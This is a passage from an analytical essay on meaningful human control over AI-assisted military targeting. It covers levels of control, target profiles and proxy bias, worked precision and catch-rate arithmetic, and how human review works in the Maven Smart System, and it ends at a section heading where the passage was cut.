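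Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from the purposes a human serves. A person should stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, be someone a court can hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. They doubt that one arrangement can suit every weapon, and quote Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, on the difficulty of specifying the right level in detail. They therefore rank five arrangements from most to least human control:

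1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

The proposed default for all weapons is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. People usually use "a human in the loop" to mean that a human approves a machine's choice, which is only level 3. That level would be acceptable in places where no civilians are present, such as deserts or the high seas. Level 4 could be enough for defences that shoot down incoming shells and missiles.

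The ranking measures who selects the target, not how carefully they do so. An officer who picks three of ten suggested buildings in half a minute is at level 2, above an officer who spends a day investigating the one building a program proposed. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with care separately, by requiring systems to give understandable reasons for their suggestions and requiring forces to train staff in the systems' limits.

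### A five-part test

The accounts disagree about who must exercise judgement and when, but they overlap on what a person needs in order to exercise it. Five questions cover most of the common ground:

1. Independent information: does the person have evidence about the target that does not come from the system that proposed it?
2. Time: can the person examine that evidence, and ask for more if it is unclear?
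3. Understanding: does the person know what the system detects and where it tends to fail?
4. Power to refuse: can the person say no without having to prove the system wrong and without being punished for it?
5. Responsibility: will the person have to answer for the decision, and do they know this beforehand?

Requiring "independent" evidence is stricter than Article 36's call for "adequate" information. The evidence must be independent because the human is there as a safeguard, and an officer who sees only the system's output has no way to notice when it is wrong. The test shows whether the officer was in a position to judge, but an officer with enough evidence and time may still be careless. Holding the officer responsible gives them a reason to use that evidence and time, but it doesn't make up for a lack of either.

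Suppose an officer has an hour to review a warehouse that a program has identified as a rocket store. The file contains three days of drone footage, a report from an informant who has been inside, and a map of the nearby homes. The officer knows that the program often confuses rocket crates with pipes, can send the file back with questions, and must sign the decision. The officer's approval would pass on all five points. It would fail the first if the "informant's report" turned out to be an analyst's summary of the program's own output, however much material the file contained.

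Suppose a program has scored a man for membership of an armed group, and an officer has one minute to review the nomination. The screen shows a name, a location and a score of 87, where the threshold is 80. The officer has no other evidence and no time to find any, and may not know what the score means. A score of 87 does not necessarily mean that 87 of every 100 people with that score belong to the group. The officer is free to reject the nomination, but has no more reason to reject this one than the next. An officer who signs the approval is still answerable for it, although nobody could have judged from that screen whether the man belonged to the group.

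This minute may be defensible if a colleague spent the previous day checking the man's case. The officer may then only need to confirm that nothing has changed, much as the F-16 pilot relies on the staff who approved the compound. The test should then apply to the colleague. If nobody earlier in the process passes it either, human judgement is missing from the whole process.

In a third case, a commander launches a weapon that finds and attacks tanks on its own. The commander knows that it can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Reconnaissance has found an enemy armoured column in an uninhabited valley with no farms or building sites, so the commander confines the weapon to that valley for one hour at night. The commander could have decided against the launch and is accountable for it, but nobody can recall the weapon after launch. The decision passes on all five points as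 a judgement about one type of target in one place for one hour, but nobody will judge whether each vehicle the weapon attacks is really a tank.

A human-in-the-loop rule would forbid this launch even though it passes the test, just as it would forbid the munition that searches for radars over empty desert. The same rule would permit the one-minute approval, which fails the test.

### Whether limits set in advance are enough

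The philosopher Wood (2026) defends decisions like the commander's. Wood argues that people can control a weapon by choosing its range, munitions and sensors, the area and hours in which it operates, and the evidence it needs before it attacks. They can also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not strike. Each limit prevents some mistakes. On this view, human judgement counts as meaningful because people write the rules the weapon follows, even if no one is there when it applies them.

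Wood's main argument is that a stricter standard, requiring a human decision for every attack, would rule out weapons that few people object to. Nobody can oversee an anti-tank mine when it explodes or recall a long-range shell, and many missile defences have to fire faster than a person can decide. Wood calls such a standard a "ban in disguise". A retrospective from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that Moyes's original arguments never required physical control over an autonomous weapon, and that the idea covers the processes and doctrines through which people manage war. If so, the dispute is mainly about which limits are strict enough.

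Wood also rejects the demand that a weapon respond to moral reasons, using the example of a thermostat. Someone sets an office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that a visiting colleague needs a warmer room for medical reasons. The thermostat cannot detect this need, but the person who set it was still in control and merely careless. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without controlling where every fragment goes.

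For the same reason, Wood is more suspicious of decision support than of some autonomous weapons. The commander in the valley has to think about civilians, terrain and the weapon's faults before the launch, so the weapon carries out the commander's intent. An officer who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer, which may shape everything the officer considers afterwards. Wood says that an officer who defers to the recommendation has handed the decision to the machine and controls nothing, even while approving every strike. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this, but the argument still contradicts the usual assumption that software is safer when a person stands between it and the weapon.

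Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that limits set in advance rely on a prediction that gets less reliable with time. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. In that time the enemy can move a radar next to a hospital, and the commander's information about the area will be out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept what they call "boxed autonomy" only where the area and the period are so small that a person has in effect chosen the targets. British experience gives their position some support. An earlier version of the Brimstone missile, which could only search for targets by itself, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

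Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Wood that a person can be in control from a distance, but they question whether real commanders know enough. Before each launch, a commander would need to understand the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff can switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure that requires commanders to consider all this cannot give them the knowledge they need.

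Wood has since acknowledged a related difficulty in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026). Users of an opaque system, one whose workings nobody can follow, may not know what mistakes it could make, in which case they cannot choose limits that would prevent them. The commander could avoid building sites only because someone had already discovered the problem with bulldozers.

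Wood's case is therefore strongest for simple, well-tested weapons aimed at military equipment in places without civilians. It is much weaker for attacks on people, because a person, unlike a tank, may surrender or stop taking part in the fighting after the commander has set the limits. Wood says that a mistaken strike on a bulldozer would still be under meaningful human control if the commander knew of the risk and took precautions. That may be right about control, but protecting the bulldozer's driver would have required someone to judge whether the vehicle was a tank.

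### Whether a human at the moment of attack makes things better

Some arguments for involving a human at the moment of attack do not depend on how accurately a machine selects targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that a decision to kill must acknowledge the victim as a person. When a machine selects the victim, nobody has decided that this person should die, which Sparrow considers profoundly disrespectful.

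In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) doubts that the moment of decision matters so much. Suppose one operator targets a person in an enemy uniform who is carrying a rocket launcher towards a base. Another operator instructs a defence system to attack anyone in the same area who fits that description. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two decisions. Sparrow's supporters could reply that only the first operator had a particular human being in mind. But this reply does little to defend rapid approvals, because an officer who looks at a score for one minute hardly acknowledges the victim as a person either.

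Davidovic also objects that a human may make the results worse. Some defences must respond faster than people can, and a swarm of hundreds of drones may share more information than an operator can follow. If tests show that such a system makes fewer mistakes without a human, safety is a poor reason for adding one. People in combat also act out of fear and anger, which machines do not feel. It takes experiments to find out how often human reviewers correct a machine's advice and how often they make it worse.

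Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that better average performance does not settle the question, because people and machines make different mistakes. Researchers have fooled image-recognition systems into labelling a school bus an ostrich and a toy turtle a rifle, errors that a person would catch at once. A system could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still bomb a bus that any soldier would have spared. Wood and Rebera give a simpler example, in which a program flags an unarmed man as a threat and a guard reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. They add that even when a target is lawful, a person may notice reasons to spare it that nobody thought to write into a program.

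These replies hold only if the reviewer can see something the machine missed. The guard had video to watch and so could correct the mistake. A guard who saw only the word "threat" would have had to guess whether to reject the alert, and guessing would block correct alerts as well as false ones. Davidovic's objection is therefore strong when reviewers are poorly informed and much weaker when they have independent evidence and time to use it.

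Changes made during development may leave even a good reviewer less able to catch a system's errors. Developers test a system together with its operators, and often change the display or the training when the two perform badly together. Davidovic imagines a program that identifies targets better than people do, but whose testers keep rejecting correct results when the target is near something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the confusing detail from the display, the testers agree with the program more often, and the measured accuracy rises. The change is reasonable as long as the object is never a school bus, but if it ever is one, the operator will not be able to see it.

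## How human choices are coded into a target profile

Before an operator or reviewer looks at a screen, other people have decided what the system will treat as a target and expressed that decision in its target profile. Richard Moyes, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", analysed these profiles in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper he wrote in August 2019.

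Moyes begins by contrasting shells with mines. A gunner fires a shell at a particular place and time because someone believes the enemy is there. A person who lays a mine instead chooses a kind of thing to attack, and the mine explodes whenever its sensor registers something that fits. A common anti-personnel mine responds to a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Its designers wanted it to explode under a soldier, but a pressure plate measures only weight, so they had to turn "soldier" into a number of kilograms, which a farmer, a child or a cow can also exceed.

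Every profile covers the things its designers want to attack and anything else that fits. The number of other things that fit depends on the features used. If a weapon recognises the sound of particular enemy ships, few other objects will match. Moyes argues that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and that the difference between the two shows up more often as the system encounters more objects.

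Moyes was writing about weapons that attack without further human action. Nomination software can use profiles in the same way, except that a match puts a person or a building on a list. To build a profile, people have to choose the category they want to find, the observable features that stand in for it, the past cases to use as examples, and the score at which the software reports a match.

### Tanks, radars and buildings

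A category is easiest to code when its targets cannot work without producing a signal that sensors can measure. An air-defence radar, for example, has to emit radio waves to find aircraft. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how the Israeli Harpy compares each emission it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without human confirmation. Sari argues that people still do part of the selecting because they set the category and its criteria, while the weapon finds the individual radars.

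Tanks are almost as convenient to profile. Their shape, heat and noise come from the armour, engine and gun that make them tanks, and they are military objectives wherever they are. The Dutch peace organisation PAX says simple, fixed profiles are one reason some existing weapons have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns. PAX's *Increasing complexity* (2023) adds that these weapons stay in one place with their users beside them, so the users know what is nearby.

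Even a profile for vehicles can be too broad. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to attack armoured vehicles with a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. On a road with civilian traffic, the weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many cars and lorries are around. Testing may not reveal this problem, because if engineers try the weapon only on armoured vehicles, every test will succeed, and they may tell the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. They could narrow the profile to the heat pattern of one type of tank, but the weapon might then miss a tank whose engine has cooled.

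Buildings are harder to describe in a target profile. In February 2025 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI brought together 15 experts to discuss hypothetical systems, including munitions that search for weapons stores and for temporary command centres. Its *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* reports that both systems relied on features such as a building's shape, layout, architectural style and materials. The experts worried that developers would overlook regional differences in how people build.

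They considered the command centre a riskier case than the weapons store. A weapons store is military by nature, but an ordinary house becomes a command centre when officers move in and may stop being one when they leave. A profile for a command centre usually has to include the movements of people in and around the building. If the training data contain too few examples of local religious life, the system may classify a house where neighbours meet to pray as a command centre.

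### Membership of an armed group

Sensors such as drone cameras and phone masts cannot directly measure whether someone belongs to an armed group, and a member may wear no uniform and carry no weapon. Developers therefore use proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for membership, as a postcode can stand in for income. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that can mark someone as a potential target because their daily behaviour correlates with that of other suspects.

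Civilians also do things that a target profile treats as signs of a fighter. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system whose programmers assume that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy. Fighters may well use such cards to hide their identity, but migrant workers use them too. A group of men with rifles may be fighters, hunters or guests at a festival.

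Developers can combine several proxies, which helps if innocent people rarely match more than one, but helps much less when the proxies have a common cause. A migrant worker with a prepaid phone may also move house often, share a room with other men and call numbers abroad. A system could treat these as four separate signs of membership when all four result from working far from home.

Legal status is even harder to code, because resembling a fighter does not make a person a lawful target. SIPRI explains that in a war against an armed group, a person's status depends mainly on whether they take a direct part in hostilities or perform functions that indicate membership of the group. Two drivers might make the same trip to the same village at the front, one carrying mortar shells for a gun crew and the other carrying rice for the residents. Their phone records could be identical, although only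 the first might be taking a direct part in hostilities.

A person who loses protection from attack, such as a man who carried ammunition only on Monday, can regain it before the target profile is updated. A fighter can gain protection in seconds. Brehm (2019) notes in *Targeting people* that the law protects anyone who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

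SIPRI's experts considered a munition that would not attack if it detected arms raised above a person's head. Several objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways. A man with a broken shoulder could not make the gesture. Surrender is also rare, so a training set will contain few examples.

Moyes warns that adding a second profile as a safeguard, for things the system must not attack, such as ambulances, could reverse the legal starting point. People and objects are generally presumed civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but with this profile civilians would have to display the right signs to be safe. For example, a family car taking a wounded neighbour to hospital is serving as an ambulance, but the profile could miss it because it has no red cross on its roof.

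Lawyers disagree about how specific a profile must be. Some told SIPRI that very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context. Others hold that the law of war gives armed forces broad discretion in developing profiles. SIPRI itself holds that this discretion ends where a criterion is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. If that is right, a force that uses a proxy needs to know how often the proxy is wrong.

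Sari's account of the duty to verify targets suggests another limit on what developers can decide in advance. The duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, and it requires classifying the target legally as well as establishing facts. Developers who define a category months earlier cannot classify a person the system has not yet found, so someone still has to establish facts such as what a particular driver was carrying.

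### The past cases that serve as examples

Developers of a machine-learning system supply past cases with labels, such as "member" and "not a member", instead of writing out all the criteria. The program finds patterns that separate the two groups, so the labels determine what the system looks for.

Two people can check each other's label for a tank by looking at the same photograph, but the label for a member of an armed group may come from an informer, an interrogation or an old intelligence file, and nobody may be sure that it is right. Someone also has to decide who counts as a member. An armed group that governs territory may employ police officers, teachers and payroll clerks as well as fighters. If a developer labels all of them "member", the program will look for people who resemble clerks as well as fighters. Israeli officers reportedly made contested choices about labels and thresholds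 for Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza.

*The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) argues that labels for terrorist suspects are likely to contain racial and religious stereotypes. For example, a developer could build in the assumption that any devout Muslim is "extreme". Developers also discard data they consider unimportant, which can remove the detail that would have shown a pattern to be innocent. Bode and Bhila point out that Project Maven was started to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups in mind. Bode and Bhila do not measure whether this affected Maven's results.

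Administrative habits can have the same effect. Moyes recalls reports that US officials assessing drone strikes could presume that men of military age were combatants. He asks why an office that accepts age and sex as sufficient evidence about the dead would not accept them as evidence about targets. A developer who used such casualty records as training examples would teach the program to treat being a man of military age as a sign of being a combatant, even though nobody had written that rule.

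Accurate records can mislead too. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that an agency finds more suspects in the places it watches most. Suppose two equal-sized districts each contain 100 members of a group. The agency watches one district closely and identifies 60 of them, but only 10 in the other. Every label of "member" may be correct, yet a program trained on these records would treat living in the first district as evidence of membership. Deleting the district from the data might not help, because the program could find the same pattern in the phone masts people use. The skew can grow if developers retrain the program on the nominations reviewers approved.

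### The threshold and the number of wrong names

The trained program gives each person a score, and a higher score means a closer match with the examples. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is listed. Lowering it catches more true members and almost always more people who are not members.

Three numbers determine how many of the names on the list are right. Let p be the share of the population who are true members, s the share of those members whom the system flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags. In a population of N people there are pN members, and the system flags spN of them. There are (1−p)N other people, and it flags f(1−p)N of them. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, so N cancels out:

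precision = sp / (sp + f(1−p))

In this invented example, a program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are members of an armed group, so the share of members, p, is 2 percent. The program's users can choose between a strict and a loose threshold.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of members flagged (s) | 80% | 90% |
| Share of others flagged (f) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Members flagged | 16,000 | 18,000 |
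| Others flagged | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Total flagged | 20,900 | 37,600 |
| Precision | 77% | 48% |

Almost one name in four is wrong with the strict threshold, and more than half are wrong with the loose one. An error rate of 2 percent wrongly flags 19,600 people, because the system applies it to 980,000 people who are not members.

The additional names are also less accurate than the average precision of the full list. Moving from the strict to the loose threshold adds 16,700 people, but only 2,000 of them, about one in eight, are members of the group.

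Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the program classifies correctly, is a misleading measure of either result. It is 99.1 percent at the strict threshold and 97.8 percent at the loose one, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate, because 98 percent of the population are not members. An officer told only that a system is "98 percent accurate" therefore learns very little about the people on its list.

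Precision also depends on where a force uses the system. Suppose staff use the program with the same strict threshold in another region of 1,000,000 people, where only 2,000 are members. If s and f stay the same, the program flags 1,600 members and 4,990 others, and precision falls from 77 to 24 percent. It falls because there are fewer members to find, just as the heat-seeking weapon hits more civilian vehicles on a busy road. In a real conflict nobody knows p exactly, so a force that overestimates the size of the armed group will also overestimate the precision of its list.

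War can also change s and f. Families who flee an attack change address, travel at odd hours and share phones. A program trained before the attack may classify this behavior as suspicious, which would raise f even if no one changed the threshold. SIPRI calls the general problem "data drift", meaning that conditions no longer match those in the training data.

People can use the formula to calculate what each threshold would do, but they must decide for themselves how many innocent people they will accept on the list in order to identify more members. A commander who fears missing a fighter before an attack might prefer the loose threshold. A legal adviser might reject even the strict one unless staff check every name against other evidence, because 4,900 innocent people would otherwise be at risk.

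Since the threshold may be one number in a settings menu, staff can easily mistake it for a technical detail. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, treats decision-support systems as part of a longer trend of turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds. It cites the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure for expected civilian casualties used in proportionality assessments. Such numbers help large organisations act consistently, but they also allow a subordinate to apply a judgement many times without knowing who made it or why.

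### Accuracy measured against the wrong standard

Developers measure s and f by comparing the program's results with labels, so any errors in the labels carry over into the test.

In the invented example, suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 "members" are clerks and teachers who work for the group's civil administration and take no part in the fighting. They are civilians in law, but the developers labelled them members. The strict threshold flags 80 percent of them, or 4,000 people, along with 12,000 actual fighters. The test counts all 16,000 as correct, so the measured precision is still 77 percent. Only 12,000 of the 20,900 people on the list are fighters, so if everyone without the label is a protected civilian, at most 57 percent of the people on the list are lawful targets.

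More data would not reveal this mistake if the same people labelled it by the same rule. A better program might make things worse, because it would find the clerks more reliably. If, instead, some people labelled "not a member" are secret fighters, the list is better than the test suggests. In both cases, the measured precision is only how well the program reproduces the labels. Only a separate check can show whether the labels match the law's definition of a target.

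### Bias against particular groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. At the strict threshold, the invented program wrongly flags 4,900 people, or 0.5 percent of non-members. Suppose 50,000 of these non-members are migrant workers, and the program flags 5 percent of them, or 2,500 people, because of their phones and frequent moves. The other 2,400 wrong names would come from the remaining 930,000 non-members, an error rate of about 0.26 percent. The migrant workers would be about nineteen times as likely as other non-members to appear on the list, although the overall figures would be unchanged.

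Researchers use "bias" in more than one sense. A system that developers tune to find tanks rather than lorries has a useful bias in the neutral, statistical sense. SIPRI uses the word for an unintended, systemic and unfair tendency to favour or disfavour certain people. Blanchard and Bruun trace such bias to existing inequalities in society, to choices made during development, and to use in settings the developers did not anticipate. For example, a tool trained on rural data may misjudge threats in a city.

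Bias can also cause an assessment to leave out civilians. Software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target will undercount people without phones. Software trained on images with few wheelchair users may fail to detect them. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities can make up as much as 30 percent of a population during a conflict, compared with about 16 percent in peacetime, so data from before a war would underrepresent them. The commander could then approve a strike based on a casualty estimate that omits some of the people most in need of protection.

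The evidence gives good reason to expect these errors but does not show how large they are in any system that armed forces use. SIPRI relied on published research, five interviews and hypothetical cases. Blanchard and Bruun take their documented examples from civilian life, such as facial recognition systems that recognise people with darker skin less reliably, and they describe the military side as relatively underexplored. Military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to gather the missing evidence.

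Better data would reduce some of the errors. But to build a training set that reflects local dialects, families and religious customs, developers have to collect more information about local people, which can mean more surveillance. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, so technical solutions alone will not remove it. For example, someone who knows the region might tell developers that prepaid phones are common among labourers, which a team given only more phone records might not think to check.

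### Whether a profile is easier to check than a hunch

Defenders of target profiles can reply that human analysts use proxies too. An analyst may distrust young men with prepaid phones without ever stating the assumption, and Bruun and Bo acknowledge that biased assumptions led to terrible military decisions long before AI. A written profile can at least be inspected. A lawyer can object to one of its criteria, and a tester can run it on the records of known civilians, count the errors for each group and see how the list changes with the threshold. In the example of the migrant workers, a simple comparison between groups would expose the problem before anyone used the list, while finding the same habit in a hundred analysts would be much harder.

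This is a strong argument for making assumptions explicit. SIPRI supports part of it, suggesting that official reviews of new weapons could test for discriminatory results across demographic groups. But a program used at headquarters may not count as a weapon, so it might not get such a review.

The argument is also weaker for machine-learned profiles, because there may be no readable list of criteria. Moyes warns that the features behind a false match may have nothing to do with any likeness a person could see. Moyes (2019) later proposed banning weapons with machine-learned profiles if commanders do not know which characteristics would actually trigger an attack. SIPRI found that specialists disagree on whether audits can solve this. Some rely on tools that examine a model's design and behaviour, while others think such systems cannot be audited well enough.

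Testers can count a program's errors without understanding their cause. If the program wrongly flags 5 percent of migrant workers in a fair test, that is a good reason not to use it. But such a test covers only the groups and conditions that someone thought to include, so a commander could not learn from it whether the program would wrongly flag an innocent pattern of behaviour that first appears after the war begins.

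Access to training data is another difficulty, because private companies build many of these systems and may treat the data as a trade secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without seeing its training data, but it is unclear how many states take this position.

Even with full access, testers need cases where they know the right answer. They can test a tank profile by driving tanks, tractors and buses past the sensor. Testing a profile of armed group membership requires people whose role someone has established without using the program or its training labels. Establishing those roles takes the same slow intelligence work that the software is supposed to save. Without that work, testers can confirm only that the program's results match its makers' judgments.

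## What a human reviewer can catch

If testers cannot establish in advance how often a profile is wrong, the remaining safeguard is a reviewer who catches wrong names and buildings as the software proposes them. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on their skill and care, what the screen shows, how many nominations arrive in a shift, and where the evidence comes from.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The American company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported more than 50,000 users in *Written Statement for the Record*.

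### What appears on the screen

Before Maven, analysts who wanted to check a suspected missile launcher might have to consult several disconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different places. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts all the sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

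Suppose a drone films a launcher under some trees. A computer-vision model, software that recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen. The user confirms or corrects the model's label and can view data from other sources on the same spot. If the user selects the launcher as a target, another program proposes a ranked list of aircraft or missile units that could hit it, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The software then sends the request to whoever must approve it and later displays the result of the strike.

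Users can also ask a language model questions in ordinary English, have it analyse uploaded documents, and have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the model can list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A reviewer may therefore see the launcher as a box in a video, a line in a ranking or a sentence in a summary, and can check the label by eye only in the video.

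CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for "validating" the labels. Here that means confirming that an object labelled as a launcher is one, which is a much smaller task than the legal and military check known as validation in the targeting cycle. A force could therefore truthfully report that a human had validated every detection even if nobody had considered the risk to civilians living nearby.

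The approval can also be the last human step for some time. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, 2026) that a force can automate parts of the platform so that the software connects the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile to confirm.

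### Mistakes that a picture can and cannot reveal

A reviewer can correct a label when the picture contradicts it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's score fell to 30 percent. The software has improved since. The analysts were identifying tanks themselves, not checking Maven's answers, so the tests did not measure how often reviewers catch its errors. But the results suggest that people could correctly identify things in those images that the software got wrong.

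The display can help or hinder a reviewer. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, described its first use in Somalia in an interview with Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). The software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team also had to choose between outlining a person and covering the person with a blob, which could hide the detail a reviewer might need to tell whether an object on the person's shoulder was a weapon or a tool. Later the same software found someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had spotted, so software can also catch what reviewers miss.

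Other mistakes can occur even when the label is correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly labelled the vehicle, but the mistake was about who was in it and why it was there. A reviewer would not have caught that mistake by confirming the label.

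A reviewer may be unable to tell from overhead imagery that a building's use has changed. A clinic that used to be a barracks may look the same from above as it did before, even if the image is sharp and the reviewer studies it for a long time.

### What the speed figures measure

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

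This is good evidence that software can replace much of the labour, but it does not measure how well the 20 people reviewed their targets. Probasco does not define "performance", and the general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. A cell could match the older one's output while approving more or fewer wrong targets. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, which are easier to judge than a house in an occupied town.

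A more dramatic figure from the same exercises, the time taken to pass on a target's location, has even less to do with review. In the first exercise, software found an inflatable tank in satellite images and sent its location to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, and that later versions took less than a minute. Sending a location faster takes no time away from the reviewer, and could leave more time for checking it.

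Probasco writes that army leaders want firing units using the system to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If 20 people did nothing else, and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Dividing the day by the number of targets, which gives about 86 seconds each, doesn't show how long each one was reviewed, because staff may have examined many of them at length before the war. In the U.S. Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says the first day followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets.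 Manson also told Hendrix that the total need not be due to AI, and it depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available.

The figure does indicate how many targets needed a last check within about a day to confirm that each was still what its folder described. Careful work done months earlier does not remove that need, as the strike on a school in Minab that same day showed.

Later totals probably include more targets that staff found during the war. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Nobody appears to have published how many of these were on the lists before the war began, so the average does not show how long each target's review took either.

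Officials also describe the gain in terms of speed. Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These are presumably different stages, but the statement defines neither. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop that AI cuts some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions. Both of Cooper's claims can be true if the seconds refer to searching data, but the assurance about human decisions means much less if they include the time in which someone judges the target.

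The number of targets the system can process each day may be the most important figure for a reviewer. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, put it at about 1,000 before the system had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Even if few of those targets are struck, each one that staff nominate needs a review.

### How the catch rate changes the list

The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that a human reviewer rejects. In an invented example, software and staff produce 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

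If a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors and reject nothing else, they approve 980 targets, including 80 wrong ones (8.2 percent). If they catch 80 percent of the errors, they approve 920 targets, including 20 wrong ones (2.2 percent). A human approves every strike in both cases, but the first leads to four times as many wrongful attacks.

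Real reviewers also reject some good nominations. Let w be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the catch rate, and r the share of good nominations that reviewers reject. Then:

share of approved targets that are wrong = w(1−c) / (w(1−c) + (1−w)(1−r))

| Catch rate (c) | Good nominations rejected (r) | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0% | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |
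| 80% | 0% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 800 | 80 | 10.0% |

In the third row, reviewers catch most of the errors but also reject 90 good targets, so more than half of their 170 rejections are mistakes. A launcher that a reviewer wrongly rejects may fire on a town that evening, and a commander who hears of several such cases will probably press the reviewers to approve more.

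The last row describes reviewers who reject one nomination in five at random. Their catch rate is 20 percent, but the list they approve is as unreliable as the list they received. They prevent 20 wrongful strikes only because they approve fewer nominations, and that benefit disappears if staff replace the rejected nominations with new ones of the same quality. A catch rate therefore means little without the rejection rate for good nominations.

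Reviewers can partly avoid this trade-off by asking for more evidence before they decide, but that takes time. Ten reviewers working a twelve-hour shift without breaks have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes for each of the 1,000 nominations if only one reviewer looks at each case. With 5,000 nominations, they would have 86 seconds for each. The force would need 84 reviewers to spend an hour on each of the 1,000.

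Seven minutes may be enough to review a tank in an open field but far too little for a house, so it makes sense to give harder cases more time. If reviewers spent four minutes on each of 900 easy cases, they could spend 36 minutes on each of the remaining 100. However, it is difficult to know which cases are hard. If reviewers sort them by the software's confidence scores, mistakes with the highest scores will get only four minutes. Choosing some of the cases for longer review at random would expose at least a few of these mistakes.

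### Why more reviewers may not help

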